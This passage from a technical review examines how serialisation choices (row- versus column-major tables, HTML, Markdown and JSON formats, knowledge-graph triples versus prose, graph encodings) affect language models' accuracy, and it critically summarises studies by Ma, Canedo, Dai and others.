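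Every value appeared only once in its table, so Ma and colleagues could trace wrong answers to the cells they came from. Nearly all the answers were cells from the table. On the widest tables, when Qwen2.5-Coder read row-major text, its answer came from the right row 69.0% of the time, the right column 4.0% of the time, and both 2.7% of the time. Picking a cell at random would give the right row 25% of the time and the right column 1.6% of the time, so the model usually found the right row but chose the column almost at random.

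On the tallest tables with column-major text, the same model took its answer from the right column 77.0% of the time and from the right row 7.0% of the time. The answer from a tall column-major table is therefore likely to be the right kind of fact about the wrong person, while the answer from a wide row-major table is likely to be a true fact about the right person that answers a different question.

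The better order only partly solved the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder still scored about 49% on the tallest tables with row-major text and 42% on the widest with column-major text, calculated by adding the differences in the table to the low scores.

### Grouping without a table

If closeness in the prompt is what matters, it should matter without rows and columns too. Ma and colleagues tested this with lists of labelled records, such as these two:

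```
Grouped:     Red=lamp | Red=river | Blue=river | Blue=chair
Interleaved: Red=lamp | Blue=river | Red=river | Blue=chair
```

The question is which value occurs in both Red and Blue, and the answer is "river" in either order. The lists in the experiment had four groups of 8 or 16 numbers each. The researchers changed only the order of the records, splitting each group into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 separate blocks.

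Qwen2.5-Coder answered 36% of questions correctly when each group's 8 values were in one block and 24% when the groups were fully interleaved. With 16 values per group, accuracy fell from 33% to 11%. Across both sizes, full interleaving lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), and each doubling of the number of blocks lowered it by about 5.

Every record here has its own label, so the model never has to count positions. The result therefore supports the claim that scattering related items makes them harder to use, but it provides little evidence about how well models match positions, which tables require. The scores are also low, and the interleaved results are not far above guessing, since picking a value from the Red group at random would be right one time in eight, or one in sixteen.

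Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tables were synthetic with no repeated values, that both tasks were narrow, and that they ran the list test on only one model. They also did not preregister the study or identify a mechanism inside the models. They had planned to use Mistral-7B as the third model but ran Phi-3.5 Mini instead. They discarded a planned experiment on cell labels after finding that it had accidentally put a row identifier beside every cell. For exact lookups in a working system, they recommend a database query.

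### Wide tables and larger models

Their models have only a few billion parameters and had to answer immediately. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on row-major CSV. The usual task was to predict a category for new rows from labelled examples. In one test, they included the answer as a column in every row, so Claude only had to find that column among up to 60 others and copy it. It scored at or near the maximum at most widths, with no clear decline as columns were added.

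This is good evidence that a frontier model can follow a column through wide row-major text. The task was easier than the lookups, though, because every row used the same column, and a column of category labels may stand out among columns of measurements. The test also had no column-major version, so it can't show whether the order still made a small difference.

Claude could find a column, but it did poorly when it had to combine many of them. In the ordinary prediction task, Garnelo and Czarnecki mixed each dataset's columns into different numbers of new columns, which approximately preserves the useful information. Eight standard statistical methods did as well or better with more columns, but Claude did worse. With about 16 or more columns, it was no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common category. Rounding the numbers to fewer decimal places made no difference.

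Zhang and colleagues also found that tables with more than 20 columns were difficult for every kind of system they tested. Relational locality could explain part of this for models that read the table as text, since a wide row-major table puts values far from their column names. It can't explain all of it, because systems that wrote database queries had trouble too, even though software looked up the values for them. A system may choose the wrong column when there are many. Long tables were also difficult, and GPT-4o fell to 28.9% on them.

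### Where the column names go

Ma and colleagues ran a further experiment on 16 combinations of row and column counts, with 150 new tables for each. They also tested a third version, column-major text with all the column names listed once at the top. Average accuracy was 34.0% with row-major text, 36.4% with column-major text that had each name beside its values, and 6.0% with the names at the top.

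The third version fails because it puts each value far from both its column name and the rest of its row. Anyone who turns a table on its side to help a model should therefore move the column names too. The column-by-column JSON described earlier does this by putting each column name directly before its list of cells.

The experiment also found that accuracy on row-major text fell more with added columns than with added rows. Each doubling of the number of columns multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.41, which would take an accuracy of 50% down to about 29%. Each doubling of the rows multiplied the odds by 0.80, which would take 50% to about 44%. Column-major text with local names showed the opposite pattern, with the odds multiplied by 0.71 for each doubling of columns and 0.41 for each doubling of rows.

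Ordinary JSON records keep each row together and repeat the column names, so they should make it easy to match each value to its row and column. In *TABQAWORLD*, JSON did better than Markdown and LaTeX on lookups but worse on questions that require an ordered calculation across several rows. Repeating the names makes each row longer, which moves the values in neighbouring rows further apart and can hurt when a question needs a whole column.

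### Shuffled rows and columns

*The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each table's header row first, shuffled the data rows and the columns, and removed the roughly 1% of questions that depend on order, such as what is in the last row. Random shuffles sometimes made a model's answers worse, and orders chosen to cause errors did more damage. The paper reports that the weakness isn't limited to small or open models. A table with 8 data rows and 8 columns has about 1.6 billion possible orders, so testing one of them gives little information about the worst case.

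*RoTA* (2026) reports that shuffling a table changed its method's answers much more than its accuracy. The method gives a general model both the text of a table and a separate encoding of its structure. The researchers shuffled the text and left the encoding unchanged. Accuracy fell from 65.4% with the original order to 60.1% after shuffling the rows, 60.3% after shuffling the columns and 57.3% after shuffling both. The system gave the same answer before and after the full shuffle only 55.0% of the time, and many of the changes were presumably from one wrong answer to another. An earlier method of the same kind, TAMO, gave the same answer 50.6% of the time.

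This instability occurred even though the structural encoding still held the same information. Two people who sort the same spreadsheet differently could therefore get different answers to the same question.

### Does the format still matter?

The earliest comparisons of table formats, from 2023, already disagreed. Borisova, Barth and colleagues (2025) report in *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* that Sui and colleagues found GPT models did better with HTML and XML than with Markdown or JSON, while Singha and colleagues found HTML worse than JSON for finding facts and transforming tables. The models in those studies are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

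Borisova and colleagues found much less variation. They collected 3,017 tables from scientific papers, Wikipedia and company earnings reports, and gave them to models as HTML, XML, LaTeX or a Python dictionary, a structure similar to JSON. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose size is not public. On average, performance differed by at most about 4% across the four text formats. The researchers suggest that models have become less sensitive to format because they saw all these formats in training.

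Their scores measure how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference text, since many of the tasks involved describing a table. Such scores can miss a single wrong number in an otherwise similar sentence. The difference between formats was larger for descriptions of tables from computer science papers, where the dictionary scored 0.17 on a measure of shared word sequences and the other three formats all scored 0.11. The researchers had extracted or converted those three from the papers' source files and could not recover every table, so conversion problems may account for some of that difference.

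More importantly, all four formats were row-major. The study varied the markup around the cells but not the order of the cells, so it couldn't have detected the effect that Ma and colleagues found.

Averaging over table shapes can also hide that effect when a study does vary the order. Across all 16 table shapes, Ma and colleagues' column-major text with local names scored only 2.3 points higher than row-major text (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 4.9). But with 4 rows and 32 columns, column-major text scored 58.0% and row-major text 8.0%. With 32 rows and 4 columns, column-major text scored 21.3% and row-major text 52.0%. The average difference is near zero because the study included about as many wide tables as tall ones.

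Studies that vary only the markup usually find small differences, and they disagree about which format is best:

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Mighty ToRR* (2025) | Several table benchmarks | Best and worst formats differ by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1; largest difference 0.22, for Llama 3.1 8B |
| *T2R-bench* (2025) | Writing reports from industrial tables | Markdown beats HTML and JSON by 2.7 to 4.7 points on three models |
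| *TeleTables* | Questions on telecommunications tables | HTML best for most models, Markdown slightly better for Llama models |
| *OfficeQA Pro* | Searching and answering from office documents | HTML better for 7 of 11 agents |

Part of the 0.05 difference in *The Mighty ToRR* is probably noise, because the best of several scores will be higher than the worst even if the formats are equally good. In *OfficeQA Pro*, a result of seven or more out of eleven would also happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Still, format can matter for particular models. All the GPT models in that test did at least as well with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with a form of Markdown that keeps layered headers. *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026) reports that serialisation can also affect which tables a search system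 finds.

### Tables as images

A model that accepts images can read a table as a picture instead of as serialised text. Borisova and colleagues found that models scored higher on average with images than with text, by about 1% to 13% depending on the measure. But most of this comparison was between different models, with image results from models such as Idefics3 and text results from models such as Llama 3.2 and Mistral-Nemo. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash received both, and it scored 0.33 with images and 0.31 with text on a measure of shared word sequences.

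Answer length probably accounts for much of the rest. The reference answers were often just a number or a few words, so a model that puts the right number in a long sentence scores poorly on overlap. Idefics3's answers averaged 139 characters, while the open text models' answers averaged 303 to 481. Idefics3 also had the highest overlap score of any model, including Gemini.

*TeleTables*, which measured accuracy, found the opposite. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2% with images and 85.6% with HTML. Giving the model both formats recovered most of the difference but used far more tokens. Neither study gives a good reason to replace text with images when the text is available.

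### Merged cells and layered headers

So far each column has had one name. Many published tables have headers in two or more levels, and then a value depends on several labels at once. LTEM, the format proposed by Kim and colleagues, extends Markdown to show this:

```
| Region | Revenue | << |
| ^^ | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 55 |
```

`<<` merges a cell with the one to its left and `^^` merges a cell with the one above, so the 55 is North's revenue in the second quarter. In plain Markdown, a writer would have to repeat "Revenue" or leave a cell blank.

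Kim and colleagues sorted their synthetic tables into six levels, each adding one structural feature to those of the previous level. The accuracies below are for Markdown tables, averaged over five models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Level | Feature added | Average columns | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain grid | 3.15 | 86.3 |
| 2 | Header row | 3.34 | 84.5 |
| 3 | Merged cells | 5.22 | 78.7 |
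| 4 | Headers in several levels | 6.65 | 73.5 |
| 5 | Stacked sections with the same columns | 4.20 | 85.8 |
| 6 | Several different tables together | 11.50 | 78.8 |

Accuracy falls by almost 6 points when merged cells appear and by another 5 with layered headers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the need to track which cells a header covers. But level 5, which is supposed to include both features, is about as easy as level 1, and its tables are narrower than those in levels 3 and 4. Across the first five levels, accuracy follows the number of columns at least as well as the structure. (The count for level 6 adds up the columns of several tables, so it isn't comparable.) The researchers did not vary width and structure separately, so either could be responsible for the drop.

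Marking merged cells hardly helped the models, even at levels 3 and 4, where it should have helped most if their difficulty came from missing information about those cells. LTEM, which marks merged cells, scored at most half a point higher than Markdown at every level. HTML, which also marks them, scored about the same as Markdown on tables with few merged cells and on tables with many. The kind of question mattered much more. The models answered about 95% of comparison questions correctly in every format except LaTeX, where they answered 91.5%. On questions that required a calculation over several cells, they scored only 51% to 53% in every format.

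*TableEval* (2025) found that HTML clearly helped with questions about a table's layout. Three models were about twice as good at detecting merged cells with HTML as with Markdown, although their overall scores rose by only about 2 points. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions not to mention headers, merging, rows or columns, so the questions were about a table's contents. Those contents are often clear even when the format loses the merging, but a model can't tell how many cells a heading covers if the format doesn't show it.

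The ranking of formats also changed with the data. LaTeX was the worst of six formats on the synthetic tables but second best on HiTab's real tables. On the synthetic tables, four of the five models did significantly worse with LaTeX than with LTEM, and the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no significant difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that people should test formats on the model and the kind of tables they intend to use.

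Format made a much larger difference when models wrote tables. Three models reconstructed HiTab tables from descriptions, and 96.2% of the HTML versions were at least 70% similar to the original text, compared with 41.2% of the Markdown versions. Part of this gap is unavoidable because many of the tables have merged cells, which standard Markdown can't represent.

### What happens inside the model

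The experiments above compare inputs and answers, but Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, studied what happens inside the model. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the researchers examined each layer's attention weights separately in 16 open models, using 2,000 questions from four benchmarks, including WikiTQ and HiTab.

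They describe three phases of attention. In the early layers, it is spread across the whole table. In the middle layers, it narrows to a few cells. When the question was which nation won the most gold medals, for instance, it concentrated on the cell "China" and the column name "Gold". In the late layers, attention spreads out again, while the table's contribution to the output grows.

Wang and colleagues blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points in all five models they tested. Blocking the last quarter had little effect on models derived from Llama (one lost 6.5 points) but greatly lowered accuracy in models derived from Qwen. The idea that late layers only strengthen what the model has already found therefore fits the Llama models better than the Qwen models.

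The researchers then took 200 lookup questions and recorded the 20 cells that got the most attention in the middle layers. When the right cell was among them, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2% of the time. The right cell was missing from the 20 in 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's. Many errors therefore coincided with a failure to find the right cell, as in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where wrong answers were usually other cells from the table. But 20 cells is a lenient cutoff, and the right cell was among them in almost half of Llama's errors.

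Wang and colleagues also compared Markdown with HTML. In the early layers, attention was more spread out with HTML, perhaps because of the tags, but the models' internal representations of the two formats became more alike in later layers. Accuracy usually differed by no more than 2 points. The largest difference was for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 62.4% with Markdown and 58.4% with HTML when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning step by step improved its Markdown score by 5.4 points and its HTML score by 0.4.

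The researchers call most of these format differences uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two formats overlap. Both formats were tested on the same 2,000 questions, so a paired test would have been more sensitive and might have shown that some of the differences are real.

Markdown and HTML tables are both written row by row, so comparing them can't show whether relational locality has a counterpart inside the model. Testing that would require writing the same tables both row by row and column by column, then recording, for each wrong answer, whether the middle layers attended to the correct row or the correct column.

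## Knowledge-graph triples compared with prose

In a wide table, a model has to work out from position which column a value belongs to. Triples and sentences avoid that problem, because both (Bob, score, 87) and "Bob has a score of 87" put the subject and the relation beside the value. Comparing triples with prose is therefore a narrower test than comparing tables with prose. It tests whether models do better with or without the connecting words of ordinary language.

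In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of whether rewriting triples as sentences helps language models, and concluded that it does not. Many developers had assumed that the connecting words in sentences help, since models learn mostly from ordinary text, and had built systems that rewrite triples this way before a model reads them.

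### From triples to text, and from text to triples

Their Triple-to-Text experiment used Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Each question came with a database query that finds its answer, and the query shows which triples lead there. The researchers added random neighbouring facts to these triples, in six amounts ranging from none to two rounds of expansion. They then gave the model each subgraph in one of four forms: shuffled triples, chains of triples that share an entity, sentences written by fixed rules, and fluent text written by MVP, a model that turns data into prose. They used 2,000 questions from each of two collections, LC-QuAD 2.0 and KQAPro, and 64 from a third, QALD-7. They tested ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model.

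Shuffled triples gave the best results, and accuracy fell as the input became more like natural language. The format mattered more than the number of neighbouring facts.

Dai and colleagues saw a weakness in this design. MVP might have introduced errors into the fluent text, and then the models would be failing because of bad prose. Their Text-to-Triple experiment therefore used documents that people had written. DocRED is a collection of Wikipedia passages, and ChemDisGene is a collection of biomedical abstracts. In both, human annotators had already listed the triples that each document supports. The researchers filled entities from those triples into question templates, had ChatGPT reword the questions, and asked each one twice, once with the document in the prompt and once with its triples in random order. These are GPT-4's results, in percent correct:

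| Collection | Hops | Document | Shuffled triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocRED | 1 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| DocRED | 2 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| DocRED | 3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| ChemDisGene | 1 | 46.7 | 60.9 |
| ChemDisGene | 2 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| ChemDisGene | 3 | 8.1 | 19.7 |

Scores were lower with prose than with triples in every row, by 16 points for one-hop questions about Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT, both Vicuna models and a Llama 3 model also did better with triples at every depth in both collections. Some margins are tiny, such as ChatGPT's 1.9 points on the 243 three-hop biomedical questions, which amounts to four or five questions. But all thirty comparisons favored triples, which is unlikely to be luck.

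### What the gap includes

The documents contained many things that the annotators did not record as triples, and they often left facts implicit. Suppose a passage says that a novelist spent her last years in Lisbon and is buried in the cemetery beside the house where she died. An annotator reduces this to (novelist, place of death, Lisbon), and the template turns the triple into a question about where she died. A model that reads the passage has to find the sentence, infer the place of death and name it as the annotator did, while a model that reads the triple only has to copy the last word because the annotator has already done the other steps.

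The scoring also favours triples because the questions were built from them. If a passage supports two correct answers but the annotators recorded only one, a model that gives the other loses the point. A model given the triples is less likely to do this, because the unrecorded answer isn't in them. The two-hop scores also look odd, since GPT-4 answered only 23% of the DocRED questions correctly from a short list of facts that contained the whole path to the answer. The questions may have been hard to interpret, or exact match may have rejected reasonable answers.

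In practice, if someone has already extracted the relevant facts from a document, giving the model those facts works better than giving it the document. But this finding is about extraction, and it provides little evidence about whether models read a triple more reliably than a sentence that states the same fact.

The Triple-to-Text experiment comes closer to that comparison because all its versions derive from the same triples. In that experiment, Dai and colleagues also used Vicuna's attention weights to measure how much attention the answer words receive as the model begins to respond. With the 13-billion-parameter model on KQAPro, the average was 4.69 when the prompt held triples and 2.78 when it held fluent text. Length could explain that difference, as it could explain why Llama attended more to tables than to sentences. Length is a weaker explanation when the prompt holds both formats,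 and the answer words in the triples still received more attention in that case, 2.72 against 1.62 for those in the text.

### Who writes the sentences

The comparison also depends on the quality of the prose. *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer* (2023) reports the opposite result, that rewriting triples as free text improves answers. Its rewriter was a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the task, which outperformed alternatives including MVP, the model Dai and colleagues used to write their fluent text. Both results can be right if models answer better from triples than from mediocre prose, and best from prose written for the purpose.

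*CoTKR* (2024) supports that reading. Simple rewriting into text and simple summaries both produced more wrong answers than plain triples, which the paper attributes to lost information. A more careful rewriting method did better than the triples. A summary written with the question in mind can also leave out irrelevant facts and connect the steps of a path, so a gain from it may come from reasoning already done in the summary and have little to do with the use of sentences. Cao and Liu's descriptions of tables have the same problem.

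The better form may also depend on the question. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) recommends triples for simple one-hop questions, but describes a commonsense question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly from sentences and not from triples. GPT-4o did better with prose than with triples in Oh and colleagues' test with missing attributes, which is somewhat stronger evidence than this single example that triples aren't always better.

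### Grouping facts by subject

How a graph's facts are grouped can matter more than whether they look like sentences. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) showed this in *Talk like a Graph* with simple random graphs, which have points and links but no named relations. They wrote each graph in nine ways and asked PaLM 62B, a Google model, basic questions such as whether two points are linked, how many links a point has, and which points it links to.

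Some of the nine encodings were close to prose, such as a list of sentences saying who is friends with whom. The adjacency encoding listed the links as pairs, and the incident encoding listed each point with everything linked to it. When asked to name a point's neighbours, PaLM scored 53.8% with the incident encoding, 19.8% with adjacency and 4.0% with the friendship sentences. Fatemi and colleagues think the incident encoding works best because it puts the relevant information close together.

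The advantage depended on the task. When the task was to decide whether a graph contains a loop, accuracy was 82.0% with the friendship sentences and 68.8% with the incident encoding. About 82% of the graphs had a loop, so a program that always answered yes would have matched the best of these results. The encodings also differed in several ways. For example, the friendship sentences used people's names, while the adjacency encoding used numbers.

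The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Given the same friendship sentences in the prompt, a smaller model, PaLM 2 XXS, correctly judged whether a link existed 60.8% of the time when the question asked about friendship and 42.8% of the time when it used graph vocabulary. Models may likewise answer questions built from triples more accurately when the questions share words with the triples.

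Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025), in *KG-LLM-Bench*, tested grouping on a real knowledge graph of historical countries. Each question came with a subgraph of 200 triples (the paper calls them edges), written in one of five formats. Seven models did five tasks, with 100 questions each:

- checking whether a fact is present
- finding the shortest path between two entities
- counting one entity's relations of a given type
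- counting how many of an entity's neighbours have a given property
- finding the entity with the most links

The next table shows accuracy as a share of 1, averaged over the seven models, for the version with real country names.

| Format | Average tokens | All five tasks | Check a fact | Count relations | Most links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, grouped by subject | 4,505 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
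| Edge list | 2,645 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| YAML, grouped by subject | 2,903 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Turtle | 8,171 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| JSON-LD | 13,503 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Grouping triples by subject helps with counting because it puts the items to be counted in one list. To count Uruguay's diplomatic relations in the JSON version, a model finds "diplomatic relation" under "Uruguay" and counts the items listed there. In an edge list, it has to check the relation in each triple and count the ones that match. The advantage is small here, 0.48 for JSON against 0.44 for the edge list, probably because the edge list was already sorted by subject and relation, which put the triples to be counted next to one another.

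The same grouping makes other counts harder. A link from Uruguay to Brazil sits in Uruguay's group, so the links that point to Brazil are scattered through the prompt. When asked to find the entity with the most links, models did much better at counting outgoing links than incoming ones in nearly every format. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with the rows and columns of tables.

Counting was poor in every format when the correct answer was large. Accuracy was above 80% when the answer was one and above 50% for answers up to four, but fell to around 10% for larger answers.

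Turtle and JSON-LD are standard formats for publishing data on the web. The versions that Markowitz and colleagues used represent entities and relations as codes and define each code's readable name elsewhere, so a model has to look up three codes to read that Guatemala has diplomatic relations with the European Union. Token count alone doesn't determine how well a model does, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall with Turtle, and Amazon's Nova Pro found 50% of shortest paths with Turtle and 15% with the edge list.

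Replacing the country names with invented ones changed the overall average by only 0.2 points, so the models were not answering from memory. The paper's appendix prints the edge list under an instruction describing JSON, and the JSON under one describing an edge list. If the models received the prompts as printed, the two best formats were both mislabeled. The benchmark has no prose condition, so it can't measure a gap between triples and prose.

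### Seven formats on models from 2025 and 2026

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compared prose with structured formats on much newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 125 questions were about Wikidata facts, and each came with a subgraph of up to 50 triples containing the path to the answer and other true facts about nearby entities. Canedo wrote every subgraph in seven formats and scored the resulting 5,250 answers with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

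A typical "prose" sentence in this experiment is "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea." It is a triple without the brackets and commas, and it is less fluent than even the template prose that Oh and colleagues used.

The stripped-down prose, a table with one triple per row, Turtle, N-Triples (one full triple per line) and Cypher (a language for graph databases) all scored between 0.580 and 0.589. JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML, an older web format, scored 0.495. Prose was about 0.08 above these two formats and about 0.01 below Turtle, the highest scorer. With 125 questions, a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful. On these models, stripped-down sentences and well-labelled triples worked equally well.

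Prose was also compact, averaging 644 tokens per subgraph against 2,383 for N-Triples. Canedo asked the models to quote the facts they had used and checked whether these were in the prompt. About 90% of the quoted facts were there when the models read prose or a table of triples, compared with about 80% for Turtle, even though Turtle led to the best answers. The figure for Cypher was at first only 69%, because the scoring program didn't recognise citations in Cypher's own notation, and rose to 84% after a correction. Automatic scoring can easily mistake an unfamiliar notation for an error, which can distort any comparison of formats.

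The format spread was 0.234 for one-hop questions and 0.036 for three-hop questions. It was also larger for the three cheaper models (0.160) than for the three stronger ones (0.062). Canedo explains that the design doesn't support concluding either that format affects the reading of single facts or that it stops mattering once a question requires reasoning.

### Relation names and question depth

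JSON-LD and RDF/XML, the two formats that did badly, gave relations only as Wikidata codes, so a model had to know that P166 means "award received". According to Canedo, the other five formats all included readable names, and the one-hop spread among them was 0.021. The difference may therefore have nothing to do with syntax, and adding names to the JSON-LD version might have removed it. Separating the effect of names from the effect of syntax would require testing JSON-LD with names and prose with codes, which Canedo did not do.

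The Turtle sample printed in the paper gives readable names for the entities but only codes, such as P17, for the relations. If the models received Turtle in this form, the best-scoring format also lacked relation names, so missing names can't fully explain the two bad results.

The number of hops is also confounded with the source of the questions, since all the one-hop and two-hop questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0 and all the deeper ones from QALD-10. The subgraph contained the full answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but for only 16 of the 43 from QALD. (For seven questions the answer was a count, which no subgraph could contain.) In one case the software that picked the entities had confused the poet Alexander Pope with other people named Alexander. No format can help a model find a fact that is missing from the subgraph, so the spread would shrink on the QALD questions whatever the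 effect of reasoning.

The same caution applies to the results of Dai and colleagues. On Wikipedia passages, the gap in GPT-4's accuracy between prose and triples shrank from 16 points on one-hop questions to 4 on two-hop questions, but accuracy on the two-hop questions was so low that format could make little difference.

### Whether the answer is in the prompt

Canedo found that format mattered far less than whether the prompt contained the answer path, the triples that lead from the question to its answer. One experiment kept the path and the prompt length of 50 triples but replaced the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.579 to 0.583 when all the others were replaced. The path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so only about half of the prompt was irrelevant. This test covered four of the six models and used only prose.

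Replacing the whole subgraph with one from another question, which removed the answer path, cut F1 from 0.579 to 0.005 when the models were told to use only the facts provided. When they were also allowed to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. The remaining score came from memory, as the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others.

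Dai and colleagues had found a similar but more gradual effect. They replaced or deleted between 10% and 90% of the entities in each subgraph, including those on the answer path, and with deletion ChatGPT's accuracy on LC-QuAD fell from 50.6% to about 19%. Relative to their starting scores, ChatGPT and the smallest Vicuna had nearly equal losses, 62% and 60% on LC-QuAD and 63% and 62% on KQAPro. Dai and colleagues concluded that larger models are less robust to damaged graphs because ChatGPT lost 31 points on LC-QuAD and the smallest Vicuna only 20, but ChatGPT had started from a higher score.

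In Canedo's tests, putting the answer path first, in consecutive triples, gave almost the same accuracy as a random order, with a difference of 0.006 at 50 triples and about the same at 200. Dai and colleagues had found small and inconsistent effects from sorting triples by relevance. Sorting raised the larger Vicuna's score on KQAPro from 32.8% to 37.6% and slightly lowered ChatGPT's. Their sorting program had learned from labelled examples which triples lie on the answer path, so most systems could expect a smaller gain than Vicuna's.

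The number of triples in the prompt had no significant effect on F1 when all sizes were compared on the same questions. On the 77 questions common to every size, F1 was 0.752 with only the answer path, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. Without this matching, F1 appeared to rise from 0.591 with only the answer path to 0.737 with 25 triples, because the program had skipped questions whose subgraphs were too small to fill the larger sizes, which left an easier set.

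### A retracted result

An early version of Canedo's study reported that giving models a subgraph made their answers worse on deep questions, by 0.082 at three hops and 0.338 at four. Canedo has retracted this finding because the conditions with and without the subgraph had different instructions. It would otherwise have been strong evidence that models can't reason over graphs written as text.

With the subgraph, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the facts provided. Without it, the prompt had no such instruction, so the model could answer from memory, and models remember a lot about well-known Wikidata entities. Leaving out the instruction seems reasonable when there are no facts to use, but it meant that the comparison measured the effect of the instruction as well as the effect of the graph.

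With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when they could use their own knowledge and 0.035 when told to use only the facts provided. The next table shows the results when both conditions had this restriction.

| Hops | Questions | F1 without facts | F1 with the subgraph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.014 | 0.823 | +0.809 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.046 | 0.567 | +0.521 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.044 | 0.311 | +0.268 |
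| 4 | 12 | 0.061 | 0.208 | +0.147 |

The subgraph now helps at every depth, although the four-hop result isn't significant (p = 0.109). A subgraph might still hurt in some cases. When both conditions allowed outside knowledge, the models scored 0.545 on the four-hop questions without a graph and 0.425 with one. But the instructions in that comparison still didn't match exactly, and the subgraphs contained the answer to only 4 of the 12 questions, so it's unclear whether the graph caused the lower score.

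Canedo also tried to measure how much the restriction hurts performance when the right facts are in the prompt, but could not. Only the restrictive prompt required a fixed answer format, so models phrased their answers differently under the two prompts. The restriction lowered F1 by 0.045 with one method of extracting answers from the responses and raised it by 0.039 with another, and both results were statistically significant.

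### Distance and attention

Writing a graph as a line of text inevitably separates some linked items. In *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) explain why this should harm a model that uses rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding each token's position. The model rotates a token's internal vectors by angles that depend on its position, then compares the vectors of two tokens to decide how much attention one gives the other. The further apart the tokens are, the more the rotations differ, and the less well the vectors line up on average.

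Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the original match that survives at a distance of δ tokens is approximately

```
1 − (ln δ + 0.577) / ln b
```

where b is a constant of the model, often 10,000. About 69% survives at a distance of 10 tokens, 44% at 100 and 19% at 1,000. Each doubling of the distance costs about 7.5 points.

Reordering can't remove the problem. If an entity has ten neighbours and each appears once in the text, at least one of them must be five or more places away, whatever the order. A graph's bandwidth is the largest distance between any two linked entities, under the ordering that makes that distance as small as possible. Loveland and colleagues show that the higher the bandwidth, the more attention some linked pair must lose.

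To test the account in a real model, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a list of points, each with a label and its neighbours, and asked for the most common label among one point's neighbours. The relevant neighbours ranked lower in the model's attention as distance increased, and at similar distances they ranked lower when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The researchers then added a small bonus to the attention between points that are close in the graph. On one set of graphs, this raised accuracy from 83.3% to 90.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3% to 87.9% for Ministral-3B, but only from 92.4% to 93.2% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The improvement doesn't prove that distance caused the errors, because the bonus also gives the model information about which points are close together.

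The account explains why PaLM did better when each point's neighbours were listed together, and why models counted outgoing links more accurately than incoming ones. It gives no reason to expect triples to beat prose, because both are written in a line. The relevant difference would be length, so the longer format should do worse. In Canedo's experiment, N-Triples took 3.7 times as many tokens as prose. By the formula, this should lower the match between any two facts by about 14 points, but the two formats had nearly equal accuracy.

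The formula doesn't predict the results on order either. Each triple names both entities it links, so distance can only matter between triples that share an entity. In Canedo's prose version, neighbouring triples start about 13 tokens apart, and the first and last start more than 600 apart. Under the formula, 66% of the match would remain in the first case and 24% in the second. Scattering the answer path should therefore have hurt performance, but random order did as well as path order.

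Model size may explain the discrepancy. Loveland and colleagues tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found much smaller gains for the largest, while Canedo used commercial models whose makers don't publish how they encode position. Even in the small models, a random order often worked about as well as one chosen to keep neighbours close (82.9% against 83.3% for Qwen2.5-3B on the same graphs). Running Canedo's order test on those small models would show whether scattered triples cause errors in them that larger models avoid.

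## What training on tables gains and what it costs

Developers can train a model on tables instead of looking for the serialisation that suits it. Li and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that models trained on text read tables badly, called this table tuning and used it to turn GPT-3.5 into Table-GPT. The base model is the general model that a table-tuned model started from.

A training example usually consists of an instruction, a table and an output, as Lu and colleagues describe. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from TabFact, the collection of statements about tables. The instruction is to decide whether a statement agrees with the table. The table lists the golfer Tony Lema's results at major tournaments, and the statement is that he finished in the top five at three of them. The output is "entailed", meaning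 that the table supports the statement.

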